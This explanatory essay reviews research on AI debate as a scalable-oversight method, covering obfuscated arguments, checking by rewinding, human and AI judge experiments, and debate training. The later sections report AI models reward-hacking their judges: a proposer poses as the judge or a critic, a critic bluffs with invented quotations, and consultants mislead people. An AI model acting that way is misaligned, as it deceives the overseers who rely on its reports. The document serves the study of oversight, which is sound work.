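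The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It constructs the strategy with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers. Training would have to find the strategy some other way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play this game, and the agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a more encouraging result with debate on maths problems, so the failure may not apply to debate training in general.

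An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the new definition.

Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are true, rather than distinguishing obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but this rule excludes long mathematical proofs in which every step has to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that agents might instead prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and use estimates only for less precise questions.

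This scheme closely resembles Christiano's 2014 betting scheme. Alice's reward equals the profit she would make by buying or selling, at Bob's price, a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. In both schemes, probabilities replace hearings that the judge has no time to hold. However, the 2025 paper does not cite the 2014 essay, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence. In the 2014 scheme, Judy relied on odds that both arguers accepted, whereas in the 2025 scheme only Bob gives estimates, and Alice earns her reward by finding fault with them.

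### Checking without an honest opponent

Other researchers have tried to avoid relying on the central claim. *How to Avoid Debate* describes it as particularly worrying that debate needs one of two AI models to be truthful, since this depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. The paper instead uses a single model and requires its answer to be robust, meaning that it would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong.

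In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) made this much more efficient by rewinding the model, which can't be done with a person. Developers can save a model's state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask it something else. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first because it doesn't remember the first.

The model commits to a list of the human judgements it relied on and proves that its answer follows from them. The checker then verifies a random sample of the list. If a false answer requires more than 5% of the judgements to be wrong, a sample of 60 would expose it about 95% of the time. In a small test with an image classifier in place of human judgement, the checker typically needed about 76 queries, even for a computation that used 67 million. The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the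 developers don't restore. The reasoning also has to be a precisely specified computation that consults people only at certain points, which is very different from an argument in ordinary language.

Robustness and stability exclude mostly the same arguments. Neither method can establish a conclusion that one hidden mistake could overturn. Barnes and Christiano had already said in 2020 that debate could be trusted with such a conclusion only if the argument was small.

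### What Irving thinks now

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs, along with good human input and guarantees that training will explore enough strategies. Irving, who co-wrote the paper, has since left the institute and co-founded Resolution, a research organisation working on aligning superintelligent AI.

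In his 2026 interview with Tom Reed for 80,000 Hours, he said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He thought there was a good chance, though not a certainty, that the problem would appear in more capable systems. He also said that nobody could yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that current methods would keep working as AI becomes superintelligent. That is a harsh verdict from someone who helped prove the 2025 theorem, and it presumably reflects how much the proof depends on assumptions.

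Irving doubted that today's models could settle the question. When they debate, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns, while people can keep a debate going for hours. A test on such short debates might not reveal the problem at all.

Irving still thinks opponents can help, though. He mentioned Robert Moses, the New York official who slipped clauses that gave him more power into state bills. Legislators noticed them only after they had voted. Irving thought that a second Moses, working against the first, could have stopped this by pointing out the clauses. The claim that a lie is harder to defend than to refute is plausible in this kind of case, because the trick is in the text of the bill and a skilled opponent can find it. But reading more carefully wouldn't help Bob find the false claim in Alice's argument about the factors.

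If he had to bet, Irving would bet on combining scalable oversight, the field that includes debate, with a better understanding of how models learn and how the personalities they pick up in training carry over to more capable systems.

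## Testing argument on people and machines

Researchers can test whether lies are harder to defend than to refute, and Christiano proposed a way to do so before any AI system could argue well. His essay *Human arguments and AI control*, on Arbital, is about machines that know more than their users and can explain themselves in conversation. No system at the time did both, so he suggested studying human experts, whom he called "an excellent toy model" of the problem.

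### Experts who do not care about the judge

The experiment needs a few experts, a hard question from their field, and a judge who doesn't understand the field. Like the experts in his finance and physics examples, these experts don't care about the outcome, and the judge can influence them only through incentives, such as a reward for the more persuasive of two opponents. The judge has little time and wants to decide nearly as well as the experts would if they cared.

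Christiano suggested sessions of two to eight hours. He knew of no literature on the question and expected that even trying things at random would be informative. Researchers could score a session by comparing the judge's answer with the one the experts would have given. For some questions, they could check the judge's answer against a known answer or ask a greater authority.

The hard part is getting real experts to play as if they were indifferent. Researchers could pay them according to the result, or give volunteers play money and ask them to treat the exercise as a game. Christiano thought a good-faith effort to win would matter more than the money. He also wanted the same experts to face a series of judges, so they could learn which strategies worked, and to meet afterwards to improve them. Otherwise a judge might do well only because the experts had never practised misleading anyone.

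Good results with people would still leave doubts about AI. Human experts are too polite or too poor at deception to stand in fully for an AI system. They can also explain themselves, a skill that a very capable AI system might lack. The gap between the AI and its user might also be much larger than the gap between a physicist and an undergraduate. Christiano worried less about this gap because he thought people would probably no longer be contributing to AI control by the time AI systems were so far ahead. He was more concerned that machines would think in unfamiliar ways.

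He mentioned "one possible mechanism" that he had already written about and was very interested to test, but the essay does not identify it. It may have been the betting scheme, which he had described in *Of arguments and wagers* as simple enough to implement, or the one with Teams A and B from the story about the employer.

### A green eye or a blade of grass

The 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more information than the judge instead of greater expertise, which is harder to arrange. In one game, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. The experimenters tell one player to be honest and the other to lie, since both might tell the truth out of habit if they could choose. The players talk to the judge and can draw rectangles to show which part of the picture they mean. Each may reveal only one pixel during the game.

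Suppose the picture shows a cat, and Alice says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't agree, so he says the animal is a dog and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to invent an explanation for that too, and eventually they disagree about a particular pixel, which Alice reveals.

One pixel is enough because the players can describe the others. If Bob gives a false colour for some pixel, Alice can reveal that pixel and win. If she doesn't, she in effect admits that he told the truth.

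Irving and colleagues built a website for the game and played it informally. They reported that lying was extremely difficult as long as the players knew how to play, but they gave no win rates and left a formal test for later. They acknowledged that someone could believe this result and still doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions. They suggested measuring whether longer debates changed people's bias on a subject where people tend to be biased.

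### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The paper's only measured result comes from a version of debate without people. OpenAI explained when announcing the method that language models were not yet good enough to debate in words. The researchers instead used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and a neural network replaced the human judge.

"AI safety via debate" describes an experiment in which a network first learned to recognise a handwritten digit from a few randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Then two debaters who could see the whole image each claimed a different digit, one of them correctly, and took turns revealing pixels. The debater whose digit the network rated more likely won. An image counted as a success only if the honest debater could beat all nine possible lies.

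| Pixels revealed | Network alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must commit to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The debaters' moves came from a search procedure, not from agents that had learned to argue. Before each move, the procedure tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to evaluate them. It could therefore compute exactly how the judge would react to any set of pixels, whereas nobody can predict a person's reactions that precisely. The experiment approximates very strong play but does not show that training would produce it.

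The experiment is even weaker evidence about human judges. The network did not favor any answer before the debate, and the debaters could not flatter it, confuse it with an ambiguous word or give it false information about a pixel. Even so, some lies worked well, particularly that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because the debaters could reveal only parts of the pen stroke. An honest debater could have proved that a digit wasn't an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink, but the rules did not allow it.

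The comparison with random pixels also leaves out the obvious alternative of a single honest adviser choosing six pixels. Such an adviser would presumably do much better than chance, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having an opponent.

### Physics puzzles and evasive answers

OpenAI's trials in the second half of 2019 came much closer to what Christiano had proposed, and he was one of the researchers. Barnes and colleagues began by having online workers read debates made up of short free-text statements. They planned to compare the workers' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, right or wrong. But the workers tended to rush. The researchers then found very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

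Barnes and colleagues eventually settled on questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, a far stricter test than whether debate helps at all. They wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage, as it does in the theory.

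The dishonest debater had several ways to avoid a direct answer. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density varied within the ice. The dishonest debater stalled by pretending not to understand, then asked a new question to try to take control of the debate. Christiano had feared that human experts might be poor at deception, but that does not seem to have been a problem here.

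Barnes and colleagues responded by making the debaters choose one claim and argue only about it. The dishonest debater then exploited ambiguity, claiming to have meant whatever was most convenient at the time. The researchers therefore added cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so a liar has to settle the details in advance or risk a contradiction. People can't be copied, but teams of two can approximate the procedure.

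Two later changes resemble Christiano's betting scheme from 2014. Barnes and Christiano describe deducting a little from a debater's score for choosing which claim to argue about next, much as Alice and Bob spent attention points. They also changed how judges scored probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge simply prefers whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Under a rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes, the honest figure does better on average. Neither change solved the obfuscated arguments problem, which the trials had revealed.

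### A baseline with only one side

To test what a second debater adds, Michael and colleagues introduced a comparison in 2023 called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that the expert argues for the right answer in half the cases, so a judge who always believes the expert scores 50%. Consultancy is meant to resemble ordinary training on human ratings, where nobody argues back.

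The results up to 2024 depended a lot on what the judge could see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate on a reading test. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that this success came with strong human debaters and not with GPT-4. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many errors in the human consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

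Language models soon became good enough to help in the same kind of test. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, whereas stronger consultants made judges less accurate because they were more convincing when wrong. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training the debaters also made judges more accurate.

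Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested judges who could see everything the debaters saw, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take the weaker results when judges can see the passages as a sign that some of debate's earlier gains came from finding evidence for the judge, not from better checking. This matters for the 2018 experiments, which used debaters who knew more than the judge as a stand-in for debaters who could think better. It is much easier for a debater to quote a hidden passage than to explain a subtle mistake.

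### What human judges do now

More recent experiments have tested whether debate can correct what people already believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI consultant, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

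The consultant did the most harm to people who started with mainstream beliefs. Their accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, and from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant argued against what they already believed. Debate raised their accuracy by about seven points. A lone adviser can therefore talk people out of true beliefs, and adding an opponent appears to partly protect them.

Carro and colleagues published a larger series of experiments in October 2026, with 507 participants in all. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Each participant in the basic debate condition chose a statement, read one debate, and chose again. The researchers balanced the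 groups so that about half the people began with a false belief about the general topic.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The groups started from different levels, which makes the changes hard to compare. Guessing would be right half the time, so people who gave up a false belief and then guessed could account for about half of the improvement with debate. The percentages fit 92 people, of whom 53 ended up right. If all 92 had guessed, there would have been about a 9% chance of at least 53 being right. The experiment is good evidence that debate can make people doubt a mistaken belief, but weaker evidence that they could then tell which side was right.

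Combining several people's answers worked better. With a simple vote after the debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and with a vote that gave more weight to confident voters, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These results give some support to the majority vote that Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 as a remedy for biased judges. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

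People were also right more often when they were more confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of the answers given after a debate were right. Among answers with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which made up just over a quarter of the total, 75% were right. Even that is well below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted, although their judges could spend longer on each debate.

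### When the judge is another model

Developers would probably need AI judges for most training debates, but Carro and colleagues got mixed results from them. These figures are for models that judged the same kind of debate without instructions about their prior beliefs.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
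| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these models already answered most of the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy and could mislead them. Gemma, a small model, ended up slightly less accurate than a coin toss.

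Carro and colleagues also gave models true or false beliefs through their instructions. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 answer in line with its assigned belief more often. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. It still answered wrongly about four times in five, even though one side of the debate had argued for the truth.

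Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a model judge. A stronger model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is right. The baseline is a consultancy in which the model defends its own solution, so no model has to argue for an answer it considers false. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

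Debate raised the score by between 7 and 16 points in three of the five model pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The gain came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising mistakes and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising mistakes, and the judge did much less checking when there was a critic.

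Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which adds maths problems, the same researchers say the judge needs a minimum level of ability for debate to help, although they had found in the earlier paper that the judge's raw ability did not predict which pairings would benefit.

They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge. A single independent critique gave nearly all of the benefit. This supports Christiano's idea of paying a team B to find flaws, but not the hope in the 2018 paper that each further reply would help the judge decide harder questions. The problems may have been too easy to check for further replies to matter, and the models had not been trained for debate.

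### Training with an opponent

These experiments mostly measure how often a judge is right, whereas debate is supposed to train agents to be honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes measuring how much a method favours truth-telling over deception. In consultancy, for example, if a judge believes every expert, the judge is right half the time but rewards liars and honest experts equally, so an agent has no reason to stop lying.

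*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is the most direct test so far. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge provides the rewards. Reward hacking means getting high rewards without doing the task well. In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on hard maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They used the correct answers to measure what the model had learned, but never showed them to the judge.

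Their game combines parts of two of the schemes Christiano worked on. Alice proposes a solution, and Bob earns more when the judge believes it less, as in the employer's story. But Alice's reward depends on her solution surviving Bob's criticism, and the same network plays both roles, as in the 2018 paper.

Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. About 30% of the way through training, around nine in ten of her solutions contained remarks in which she posed as the judge or as a critic. Her rewards kept rising as her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. It also stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

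Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs, he won almost every time by writing very long critiques, so the researchers had to limit them to 150 words. Telling him to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because his reward still encouraged him to object. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, he bluffed, for example by inventing quotations. Letting Alice reply helped the weakened judge considerably, even though she also resorted to capital letters and accusations. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful in training than Elasky and colleagues' results suggest, at least when a critic has learned to bluff.

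Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment around the same time. According to the Google DeepMind paper, their proposer also became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections, and the problem got worse during training.

In other runs at Google DeepMind, allowing ties or using a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. This is modest evidence for one older design choice, self-play, and against another, ties. However, Christiano had intended ties for cases where a critic used threats or emotional appeals, which are less likely to come up in maths.

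The researchers also tried rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether Alice was right or wrong. He learned to classify her solutions accurately when that was his only task. He learned to persuade the judge much more slowly, and the researchers thought this was probably because the judge was stubborn or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.
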